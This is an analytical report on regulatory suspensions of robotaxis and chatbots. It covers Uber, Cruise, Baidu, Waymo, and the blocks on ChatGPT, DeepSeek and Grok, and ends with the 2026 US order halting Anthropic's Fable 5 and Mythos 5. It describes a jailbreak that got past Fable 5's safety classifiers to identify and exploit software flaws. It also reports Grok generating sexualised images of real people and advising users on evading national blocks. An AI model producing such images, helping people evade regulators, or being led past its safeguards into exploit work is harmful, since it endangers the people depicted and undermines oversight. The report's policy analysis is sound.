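Uber's self-driving programme had a worse accident than Cruise's but a milder suspension. On 18 March 2018 one of its test cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds earlier, but the software kept reclassifying her, and the safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber stopped testing in every city the next day. On 26 March Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, suspended its right to test in the state.

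On 20 December, 276 days after it had stopped, Uber resumed tests on public roads in Pittsburgh with the state's permission. Each car carried two employees and drove only in daylight and at low speed. Uber did not return to Arizona, where it had closed its operation in May.

Uber's return to testing in Pittsburgh is comparable to Cruise's supervised tests in Phoenix, because Uber's cars had always carried a safety driver. Cruise began those tests about seven months after its crash, slightly sooner than Uber returned after its own. Uber also left the business in the end, handing its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, in December 2020.

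### The robotaxi halts of 2026

| Halt | Began | Ended | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu's Apollo Go in Wuhan, China | 1 April 2026 | By 3 August 2026 | Service in a few outer districts |
| Waymo on California freeways | 11 November 2026 | Still in force in early December | Nothing yet |

On 31 March 2026 a system failure stopped at least 100 of Baidu's driverless taxis in the streets of Wuhan, some of them on elevated roads, according to the AI Incident Database's *Entity* page on the company. Police reported no injuries. Baidu suspended the whole Wuhan service the next day. City officials said they were investigating and supervising repairs, so Baidu may have acted voluntarily or because the authorities required it. The Chinese government also stopped authorising driverless taxis nationally for several months. It had started again by late July (San Vicente (2026), *La Chine autorise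 de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*), and Momenta, another Chinese company, received a licence to test in Shenzhen (Tessier (2026), *Robotaxis en Chine*).

Baidu's taxis were back in three Wuhan districts by 3 August, about four months after they stopped, according to 凤凰网's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). They did not return to the busy city centre, and in one district customers could place orders but waited a long time without getting a car. By September, Baidu had still not publicly explained the cause or described its repairs, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026).

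California's DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026. On 5 November three of them had driven into a construction zone, and the next day another had tried to get past police cars that were slowing traffic. Waymo had already paused freeway rides in May over construction zones, recalled its cars and resumed later in the year, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reported that the DMV imposed the new restriction because the problem had come back after those measures.

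Waymo can return to freeways when it shows the DMV that its corrections work, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026). Cruise faced almost the same condition. Like Cruise, Waymo extended the halt to other states, but it kept running its taxis on ordinary streets. In early December it had no date for returning to freeways (Faisal, *Waymo's Robotaxi Rollout Is Losing Momentum*, 2026).

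### Does candour shorten a suspension?

The DMV suspended all of Cruise's driverless permits after one crash, but after repeated failures by Waymo's cars, it restricted them only on freeways. It accused Cruise of withholding information and has made no such accusation against Waymo, so candour may have led to the lighter restriction. The type of danger could also explain the difference, since Waymo can avoid freeway construction zones by staying off freeways, whereas a car that might drag a pedestrian is a danger on any street.

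Baidu is a possible counterexample because it returned without giving the public an explanation, though it may have told officials everything, and that kind of candour would affect a regulator's decision. Uber is another, because nobody accused it of hiding the Tempe crash from officials, yet it never went back to Arizona.

Cruise became much more open after the suspension. It published an unflattering report about itself, and prosecutors credited its cooperation when they settled the case, but it still had no driverless permits ten months after publishing the report. Perhaps a regulator takes longer than that to trust a company again. Boeing had also lost its regulator's trust, and the 737 MAX was cleared to fly again after 616 days. But Boeing had airlines waiting for the aircraft, while Cruise was losing billions of dollars a year on a service that its customers could replace with Waymo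 or an ordinary taxi.

The strongest reason to doubt that the DMV's distrust explains the whole outcome is that Cruise did not resume driverless rides in Arizona or Texas, where the DMV had no power. The company said it had a software fix within days, but it still had not resumed those rides 13 months later. Managers may have feared another accident, or GM may already have doubted that the business was worth the money. In either case, the taxis might not have returned even if a more forgiving regulator in California had restored the permits.

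## Chatbots blocked by national regulators

Chatbots are available almost everywhere at once, whereas a robotaxi company answers mainly to the authorities where its cars drive. Regulators in several countries can therefore face the same chatbot, with the same faults, within weeks of one another, as happened with ChatGPT in 2023, DeepSeek in 2025 and Grok in 2026. Some regulators blocked the chatbot and others only investigated it.

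| Chatbot and country | Halt began | Ended | Length | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Italy | 31 March 2023 | 28 April 2023 | 28 days | OpenAI met the first seven of nine published conditions |
| DeepSeek, Italy | 30 January 2025 | Still in force in March 2026 | Over 13 months | Nothing |
| DeepSeek, South Korea (new downloads) | 15 February 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 72 days | DeepSeek changed how it handled data |
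| Grok, Indonesia | 10 January 2026 | 1 February 2026 | 22 days | X's written promises |
| Grok, Malaysia | 11 January 2026 | 23 January 2026 | 12 days | New safeguards |
| Grok, Philippines | Mid-January 2026 | 21 January 2026 (announced) | About a week | A promise to remove image-editing tools |

South Korea's regulator recommended the halt and DeepSeek accepted, so a strict count of suspensions would leave it out.

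### Italy and ChatGPT

On 20 March 2023 a bug in OpenAI's ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. It could also have exposed paying subscribers' names, email addresses and the last four digits of their bank cards. According to Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (2024), the bug may have affected 440 people in Italy, where ChatGPT had 1.8 million monthly users.

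The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, opened an inquiry after reading about the bug in the press, and soon found unrelated problems. *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing* (Liguori and Foco, 2023) lists four. OpenAI had not told people that it was collecting their data, and it had no proper legal basis for using the data to train its models. ChatGPT sometimes gave false information about people. OpenAI's terms required users to be at least 13, but it did not check their ages.

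On 30 March the Garante's president signed an urgent order under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, that temporarily barred OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. The order took effect when OpenAI received it, and the authority's other members ratified it on 8 April. A critic on the mailing list of Nexa, an internet research centre in Turin, objected that the president had acted alone, citing extreme urgency that the order did not explain.

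The order did not tell OpenAI to shut ChatGPT down, but a chatbot cannot answer a question without processing it. OpenAI cut off users in Italy. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the company would "of course defer" to the Italian government, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT is available again in Italy* (2023).

OpenAI's managers met the Garante by video on 5 April and asked it to lift the ban. On 11 April the authority published nine conditions, listed in full in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento dell'11 aprile 2023* (2023), and said it would suspend the ban once OpenAI had met the first seven.

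| Condition | Deadline | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Explain to users and non-users how it uses their data, and show users the notice before they sign up (1, 4) | 30 April | Published a notice and linked to it from the sign-up and login pages |
| Let users and non-users object to the use of their data (2, 6) | 30 April | Put forms online |
| Correct false information about people, or erase it if correction is impossible (3) | 30 April | Took requests by form or email, and kept researching how to make corrections |
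| Stop relying on its contract with users to justify training on their data (5) | 30 April | Relied on its "legitimate interest" instead |
| Ask users' ages and turn away minors (7) | 30 April | Turned away under-13s, but admitted teenagers who said a parent had agreed |
| Submit a plan for verifying ages (8) | 31 May, to start by 30 September | Offered five options, then chose an outside company, Yoti |
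| Run an information campaign in the main Italian media, with content agreed with the Garante (9) | 15 May | Ran one without the Garante's agreement |

ChatGPT returned on 28 April, two days before the deadline, as Fortune (2023) reported.

The Garante lifted the ban without holding OpenAI to every word of the list. A press release, Garante Privacy's *ChatGPT* (2023), had said that new users would have to declare that they were over 18, but the authority let the service return with teenagers on it. ChatGPT also still gave false information about people, one of the four original grounds for the ban, and the Garante's 2024 decision described that question as far from settled. To address false information, the Garante had asked only for a way to request correction or erasure, which was sensible, because no developer could have made a chatbot fully accurate by the end of April.

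### The conditions that fell due after the return

OpenAI met the deadline for the information campaign with an interview in one newspaper, advertisements in two, a page on its own website and a proposal to make a video with the Garante. On 18 May the Garante objected strongly that it had agreed to none of this, and gave the company one day, later extended to five, to produce a better plan. OpenAI then offered to arrange messages on national television and radio. In June the Garante replied that the plans fell below its expectations and refused to let OpenAI use the Garante's logo.

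OpenAI did a little better on age verification. It met the May deadline by submitting a list of possible methods, and the Garante told it to choose one by September. On 29 September the company said that Yoti would check users' ages with an identity document or estimate them from a selfie with an average error of 1.79 years.

On 2 November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million, about 1.6% of its 2023 revenue. Of this, €5.68 million was for the failed campaign and €320,000 was for not telling the Garante about the March 2023 bug, which OpenAI had reported to an authority that had no jurisdiction at the time. The Garante also ordered a new six-month campaign.

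A court in Rome suspended the fine in March 2025, on condition that OpenAI guaranteed the full amount, and annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026. The court did not examine whether OpenAI had broken the law (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Under the GDPR, a company with an establishment in one EU country deals mainly with that country's regulator. Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, while the Italian case was still under way. The Garante argued that it could still punish breaches completed before that date, but the judge held that it should have handed the whole case to Ireland.

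The judge split the legal costs between the two sides because the question was new. *Establish, Then Escape?*, an article by legal scholars on the European Law Blog, finds the court's reasoning unpersuasive and warns of a gap in enforcement for the period when ChatGPT was launched. ADVANT Nctm's *Why Did the Court of Rome Annul the Data Protection Authority's Order* (2026) expects the Irish regulator to take up the original allegations. OpenAI had challenged only the 2024 decision, so the court did not rule on the ban itself.

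### What the ban did to people in Italy

Because the ban was sudden and covered one country, economists could compare people in Italy with similar people elsewhere. David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, then at Monash University in Australia, studied the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They compared the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days to remove the effects of anything that influenced both. Output in Italy fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban and then recovered. Use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location, rose, and so did searches for other ways around the block.

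The two economists who reported the 50% drop later got a different result from a larger sample of more than 36,000 GitHub users. Less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more and better code after the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on poor answers from ChatGPT, which was only four months old. The evidence does not support a simple claim that the ban halved programmers' productivity, and the early recovery suggests that many of them had found a way to get around the block.

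Jeremy Bertomeu and colleagues found that during the ban, shares in the Italian companies whose work was most exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in the least exposed companies. That is a large gap, given that staff could still reach the banned tool through a VPN. Investors may have feared that the ban would last or spread to other AI products, in which case the gap reflects their expectations more than any work lost in April.

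### How DeepSeek answered Italy and South Korea

The Chinese chatbot DeepSeek was downloaded millions of times within days of becoming famous in January 2025 (Garante Privacy, 2026). On 28 January, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked the two companies behind it what personal data they collected, where they stored it and whether they used it for training. They replied that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante called the answer completely insufficient, and on 30 January it barred them from processing Italian users' data.

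South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission sent its own questions the next day. DeepSeek appointed a representative in the country on 10 February and soon acknowledged that it had not paid enough attention to Korean privacy law. The commission recommended that DeepSeek stop new downloads until it had fixed the problems, and the app was removed from Korean app stores on the evening of 15 February. People who already had the app could keep using it, and the website stayed open.

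In April the commission reported that DeepSeek had sent users' data to companies in China and the United States without the users' consent. The data included what people had typed, which went to a firm affiliated with ByteDance, TikTok's owner. DeepSeek had stopped that transfer on 10 April and had added a way for users to refuse the use of their conversations for training. The commission told it to delete what it had already sent. Downloads resumed on 28 April with a new privacy policy for Korean users, and the app has been available in South Korea since.

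Italy's ban on DeepSeek was still in force in March 2026, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026), which attributes this to the company's failure to engage with the GDPR. The Garante had set its conditions for ChatGPT after talking to OpenAI. DeepSeek denied being subject to the Garante's authority, and the Garante issued no comparable list of conditions.

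DeepSeek's conduct toward regulators is probably only part of the explanation, because European law also sets a requirement that a new privacy notice cannot meet. A company that sends Europeans' data to China must show that the data will be about as well protected there as in Europe. Berlin's data protection commissioner asked DeepSeek in May 2025 to meet this requirement or withdraw its apps from Germany. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the apps to Apple and Google as illegal content.

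DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator, which closed a case against it in January 2026 after the company promised clearer warnings that its answers might be false. That case would have made little sense if nobody in Italy could reach the chatbot. The Garante's order had kept the app out of Italian stores, but the website reportedly still worked for many people. DeepSeek had also published its main models as open-weight models, so anyone could run a copy or use one hosted by another company, and an order about users' data could not cover those copies.

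### Grok in Southeast Asia

Grok is a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into his social network, X. In late December 2025, X users began replying to photographs of women by asking Grok to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok posted the resulting images publicly. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

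X limited image generation in Grok's public replies to paying subscribers on 9 January. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day, and Malaysia followed on 11 January. Malaysia's communications regulator had already sent X two notices and considered X's responses inadequate because X relied mainly on users to report abuse. It said the block would stay until effective safeguards were in place.

On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, even for paying users. The Philippines still blocked Grok a day or two later, and officials said they would not rely on the announcement. On 21 January the Philippines agreed to restore access after xAI promised to remove the image-editing tools from the version it offered there. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January, saying that X had put the required safeguards in place. Indonesia lifted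 its block on 1 February after accepting a letter from X describing what the company had done, but warned that it would block Grok again if the abuse returned.

If the global change on 14 January fixed the problem, Malaysia kept its block for nine days after the fix and Indonesia for 18, while the Philippines imposed its block after the fix. These governments were waiting for a commitment addressed to them. Users could easily get round all three blocks with a VPN, and Grok's account on X was soon generating advice for Malaysians on how to do so.

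### Regulators that kept the chatbots running

Most governments that objected to Grok left it online. On 2 January, India gave X 72 hours to deal with the images, and X removed about 3,500 posts and 600 accounts. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation on 12 January that could lead to a fine of up to 10% of worldwide revenue or a court order blocking the service. California's attorney general began an investigation on 14 January, and the European Commission opened proceedings on 26 January. X changed Grok for everyone during this period, so it is impossible to say how much the blocks contributed to the change. Britain alone was probably a more valuable market to X than Malaysia.

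Regulators in Spain, France, Poland and several German states also investigated ChatGPT in 2023, and none had reached a final decision by March 2026. People in those countries kept the service and still got much of what Italy had demanded, because OpenAI offered the new information and forms across Europe. ANSA's *More transparency, user rights from ChatGPT* (2023) reported that some of the information also went to people outside Europe. The Cross-Border Data Forum article attributes the quick changes mostly to the Italian ban and partly to the other investigations.

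In two Irish cases, companies gave way to the regulator before anyone blocked a product. In June 2024 Meta agreed to pause its plans to train AI models on Europeans' public posts, and it resumed almost a year later with better notices and an easier way to object. In August 2024 the regulator went to the Irish High Court to stop X from training Grok on Europeans' posts, and X agreed to stop permanently. Both disputes were about training, so users lost no service.

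### What a dated list of conditions can do

OpenAI received a list of conditions 11 days into the Italian ban, and the ban was suspended 17 days later. Most of the first seven conditions were easy to check by opening a web page and looking for a notice, a form or a question about age. The Garante's decision of 11 April also committed it to suspending the ban from the day OpenAI complied, so it had little room to keep ChatGPT offline while it finished an investigation that took another 18 months. The FAA had made no such commitment about the 737 MAX, and each new fault that engineers found delayed the aircraft's return.

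The deadlines worked only while ChatGPT was offline. OpenAI met the seven conditions for restoring the service, but it never satisfied the Garante on the advertising campaign, which was due after ChatGPT was back. The authority had kept the right to take urgent action again, but cutting off 1.8 million people over a weak campaign would have looked absurd. Its remaining threat was a fine, which came 18 months later and was overturned in court. Making the campaign a condition of return would have given the requirement more force, but users would have had to wait for something that did not make ChatGPT any safer for them.

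The campaign condition was also badly drafted. It required a campaign in all the main media, with content agreed with the Garante, but set no minimum audience, length or number of broadcasts. Without such minimums, OpenAI and the Garante could disagree about whether the company had complied.

The Southeast Asian governments quickly obtained commitments from X but described them only in general terms, and X's promises soon looked unreliable. In late January, after Malaysia had lifted its block and the Philippines had announced that it would, Reuters reporters asked Grok to alter photographs of themselves and their colleagues, and it produced sexualised images for 29 of 43 requests. The reporters were in the United States and Britain, so Grok may have been stricter in Southeast Asia. Without a published list of what X had agreed to change, users there could not easily tell whether it had kept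 its promises.

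## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals off its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and by that night nobody in any country could use them. Italy's ban on ChatGPT and Malaysia's block on Grok had affected only people in those countries. According to Nolan (2026), in *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model*, the US government had never before used export controls to halt an AI model that the public was already using.

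| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic launches Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive warns officials about Fable 5 |
| 12 June | The Commerce Department bars foreign nationals from both models, and Anthropic turns them off for everyone |
| 14 June | Security experts publish an open letter against the order |
| 18 June | Four members of Congress ask the department for its reasons |
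| 19 June | President Trump says he no longer sees Anthropic as a threat |
| 23 June | A customer, Legion LegalTech, sues the government |
| 26 June | The department lets selected US organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | The department lifts the order |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to vetted organisations that defend computer systems, through a programme called Project Glasswing. It released Fable 5 to the public with extra safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch each exchange and block dangerous hacking requests. A jailbreak, which gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to block, could therefore in principle give any Fable 5 user some of Mythos 5's capabilities.

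### The quarrel with the Pentagon

Anthropic was already fighting the Trump administration in court when the order came. The company's terms for national security customers prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. In February he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and it refused. On 3 March Hegseth formally declared Anthropic's models a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon ordered its offices to remove them within 180 days. These dates come from a court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

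The Pentagon had relied on two different legal rules, so Anthropic sued in two courts and got opposite rulings. In August a federal judge in California found that the company's products posed no meaningful threat and that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against it (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September the D.C. Circuit ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to keep it from doing military work (Huamani 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

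The Pentagon could therefore still exclude Claude more than six months after its decision, long after the June order had ended. A software fix could not have ended that exclusion, because the two sides disagreed about what the military may do with Claude.

It is less clear whether the quarrel also caused the June order. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw the company out. But David Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, denied any connection, and Hegseth's department did not issue the order.

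### The warning from Amazon

Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing power. Its researchers bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, took the matter to senior officials on 11 June. It isn't clear whether Amazon ran the tests on its own initiative or at the government's request, as one of Politico's sources said. Trump later described Amazon as "a competitor and a part owner that turned Anthropic in", according to Axios (2026).

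Officials then had several calls with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argued that the bypass was narrow. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told him that he was making a bad decision. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June the company received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it, "until further notice", to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, or face civil and criminal penalties. Lutnick explained how to apply for a licence but not why the company needed one, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

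The two sides disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. White House officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking the company to work with them. A person familiar with Anthropic told Fortune that the company had 90 minutes to withdraw the model and had heard nothing before then about a threat to national security. Both accounts could be true if officials spent the day describing a security flaw and called it a national security threat only at the end.

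### A serious weakness or a minor finding

Sacks gave the government's account the day after the order. He said a partner trusted by both sides had found the jailbreak, and officials had asked Amodei to fix it or withdraw the model. According to Sacks, Amodei refused, so the government acted "reluctantly" and would lift the order once Anthropic patched the flaw, Tom's Hardware reported. Sacks thought the flaw could help someone get a cyber weapon working, and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety.

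Besides Amazon's finding, officials were concerned that Anthropic had given Mythos to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecoms company, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). Semafor's sources also said the government suspected that a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, though nobody has made the evidence public. Anthropic said the White House had never raised this suspicion with it.

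Later in June, Senator Mark Warner said the head of the National Security Agency (NSA) had told him that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified test systems within hours. An editor at The Economist who relayed the remark warned against taking it literally. If the claim is even roughly right, officials had good reason to worry about anything that weakened the barrier between Mythos and the public.

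Anthropic argued that officials had overreacted to a minor finding. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow bypass. It said the bypass had turned up a few simple, already known flaws that other public models could find without one. After two weeks of further tests, Anthropic reported that every model it had tried, including its small and cheap Haiku 4.5, could also write the code that demonstrated the exploit.

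Anthropic attributed the failure to how it had set the classifiers, which deliberately block many requests that are probably harmless so that only clearly safe ones get through. By its account, the bypass had unblocked only requests within that safety margin. Anthropic distinguishes such minor cases from a universal jailbreak, which would unblock a whole class of harmful behaviour and which nobody had found for Fable 5.

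Outside specialists who knew the findings mostly agreed with Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and had seen Amazon's findings, wrote that the prompts supported defensive work. Alex Stamos, a former Facebook security chief who had spoken to technical staff involved, said the results did not look unique to Anthropic's models. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) quotes both.

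Anthropic has the stronger argument about the bypass itself, though much of the evidence is its own. Its tests show only that Amazon's researchers got nothing special out of Fable 5, not what a more determined attacker could get. A cautious official might reason that if a filter on a model this capable has failed once on something small, it may fail again on something large. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

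Anthropic and the government disagreed mainly over how much failure to tolerate. Anthropic argued that if one narrow jailbreak justified withdrawing a model, no company could release a new one, since no company can yet prevent every jailbreak. The government had no published standard for judging whether this jailbreak was serious enough to justify withdrawal.

The choice of target also raised suspicion, because officials took no action against GPT-5.5, which could reproduce the finding. An administration official told Axios that other models on the market were less capable than Mythos, and that any future model that matched it would have to go through the government before release. Two weeks later, the government asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. That makes the official's explanation more believable than it looked in mid-June, although Anthropic had received an order rather than a request.

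### From an impossible demand to a deal

On 14 June a group of security leaders organised by Stamos published a letter asking Lutnick and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to lift the order. It had 126 signatures when SC Media reported on it and nearly 150 two days later. The signatories argued that Mythos-class models were "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and that defenders would lose a tool while attackers turned to Chinese open-weight models that were only months behind.

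Some people who disliked the order also criticized the letter. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran, pointed out that some signatories had earlier called Mythos's hacking abilities a threat and were now playing them down. Zack Korman, co-founder of a security startup, noted that most defenders could not have used Mythos anyway.

Politicians in allied countries complained too. Al Carns, a British member of parliament, said hospitals, companies and researchers in Britain had been using Fable 5 when it went offline. The administration refused to exempt allies.

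On 18 June two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives sent Lutnick a letter with 12 questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They asked whether the department had tested other companies' models against the same standard, whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, what criteria it would use to lift the order, and who would decide. They requested answers by 26 June.

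Trump softened in the interview that Axios published on 19 June. Asked whether he saw Anthropic as a national security threat, he replied, "Well, not now, but a week ago, maybe." He had met Amodei at the G7 summit in France and thought Amodei had behaved responsibly. He did not rule out using the Defense Production Act, an emergency law that gives presidents power over private industry, but doubted he would need it.

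A less visible change in the government's demands may have mattered more. Around 16 June, officials wanted safeguards that were close to jailbreak-proof and a full list of the organisations that had received Mythos. No engineer could meet the first demand, so better engineering could not have ended the halt while it stood. By 18 June, officials had conceded that no model could be completely jailbreak-proof, and the two sides had begun work on a scale for grading the severity of jailbreaks. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) reconstructs this sequence from reports in Wired and Politico.

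The choice of negotiators probably helped as well. According to people familiar with the talks cited in Wingrove and Metz (2026), *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick and other officials while Amodei took a hands-off role, which reduced friction.

### Is using a chatbot an export?

Lutnick's letter was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, normally makes rules in public, but it can also privately tell a single company that it needs a licence for certain exports, effective immediately. BIS had used such letters fairly often to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, usually naming particular buyers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*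 (2026).

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was section 744.22 of the Export Administration Regulations, which lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The other was section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code, part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

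The regulation concerns particular countries, but the order applied to every foreign national, including Canadians working in San Francisco. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepted that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the fear of foreign intelligence services some factual basis, but called the order's worldwide reach unprecedented. The House members asked a similar question about the statute, which calls for consultation between agencies and public notice when the department identifies an emerging technology.

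A more basic question is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. The rules restrict transfers of controlled technology, and they treat releasing it to a foreigner inside the United States as a "deemed export" to that person's country. But someone who uses a model hosted on the provider's servers receives only its answers, not its source code or its weights (the numbers that make it work).

BIS had long made this distinction. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, it treated remote use of software on a company's servers as outside export control, as long as no technology or source code was transferred. A rule it issued in 2016 adds that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law did not cover it.

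The government could argue that access to the model amounts to a slow release of the technology inside it, because someone can ask the model a huge number of questions and use the answers to train a copy. This method is called distillation, and Anthropic has complained that Chinese companies use it. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* answers with an analogy to software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that a computer runs, but the rules still do not treat giving that version to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

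Another possible reply is that some answers could count as controlled technology, such as those that help someone build a tool for cyberattacks. Rozenshtein thought this arguable, but Lutnick had restricted the models as a whole and identified no such answers. An order limited to the weights would have been easier to defend legally. It would not have affected ordinary users, who never receive the weights, but it would have shut out some of the foreign researchers at Anthropic who could fix the problem.

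Rozenshtein called the legal framework plausible on its face on 15 June, a day before Bloomberg published the letter. Lawyers who wrote after reading it were more doubtful, probably in part because the rule concerned certain countries while the order applied to all foreigners.

### The customer who sued

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its platform on Fable 5. The Next Web (2026) reported that on 23 June the company asked a federal court in Washington to overturn the order and signalled it would seek an injunction in the meantime. It argued that the government had gone beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It also argued that the models were informational material, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions.

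The case would have been hard to win. The Act closes the usual route for challenging a federal agency's decisions, so Legion would have had to show that the department had acted wholly outside its powers. Courts rarely accept that argument against a national security measure, and FutureSearch estimated about a 14% chance that a judge would block or narrow the order by the end of 2026.

Legion dropped the suit after access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented Legion. As with the first drilling moratorium, the dispute ended before the courts settled the law, in this case whether using a hosted model is an export. The Commerce Department can therefore use the same theory again, and the next company to face it will have no precedent to rely on.

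### What Anthropic gave in return

The government lifted the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to more than 100 American institutions on a list attached to his letter, and let the company's foreign employees use it again. He kept the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On 30 June he wrote that the two models no longer needed a licence. He sent both letters to Brown, and neither named Amodei.

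Anthropic's most concrete offer was its new classifier, which blocks Amazon's technique in nearly every case but also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging. Moussouris had warned in June that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders, and that seems to have happened to some degree.

Anthropic also reported that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risk, and he pointed to CAISI when members asked who had done the analysis. His testimony fits poorly with Anthropic's account. If CAISI thought well of the old safeguards, the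 order must have been based on something else, such as the power of the underlying model. But Anthropic was paraphrasing CAISI, which may have changed its view during two weeks of testing.

Anthropic promised to give designated officials early access to new models that advance the state of the art in areas that matter to national security, so that the officials can test the models and their safeguards before general release. It also promised to tell the government quickly about serious jailbreaks, share its reports on malicious users before publishing them, and provide staff and computing power for joint research.

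Much of this extends what the company was already doing. It had worked with the government on pre-release testing for nearly two years, and officials had helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch. That access did not prevent the order, so expanding it may not prevent another.

The scale for grading jailbreaks is newer. Anthropic is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, and proposes to score each jailbreak on four measures:

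- how far it takes a user beyond what existing tools can do
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how little effort it takes to turn into a real attack
- how easily other people could find it

If Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models gave the same results, so Amazon's finding would score low on the first measure. If the government had agreed to such a scale in May, it might not have issued the order in June. But Anthropic presented the scale as an early proposal, and it has an interest in a lenient standard for its own models.

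### What stayed secret

The Commerce Department did not publish the letter of 12 June, which became public because Bloomberg obtained a copy. It also has not published the risk assessment that Kessler mentioned or said which of Anthropic's steps persuaded it. Wingrove and Metz report that officials told Anthropic only that the restrictions would end when the government's security concerns had been addressed.

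Under the terms of 30 June, the department can reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances change or if Anthropic breaks its commitments. The detailed commitments are secret, and there are no written criteria for reimposing the order. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) points out that there is also no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The firm had represented Legion, but these gaps are clear from the quoted wording.

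Fable 5 customers never had a list of conditions like the one Italy published for ChatGPT, so they could not tell in June how close the model was to returning and still cannot tell what would take it offline again.

### What the forecasters expected

The order attracted a lot of betting and at least one detailed public forecast, so it is a rare chance to test whether anyone can predict, during a suspension, how long it will last.

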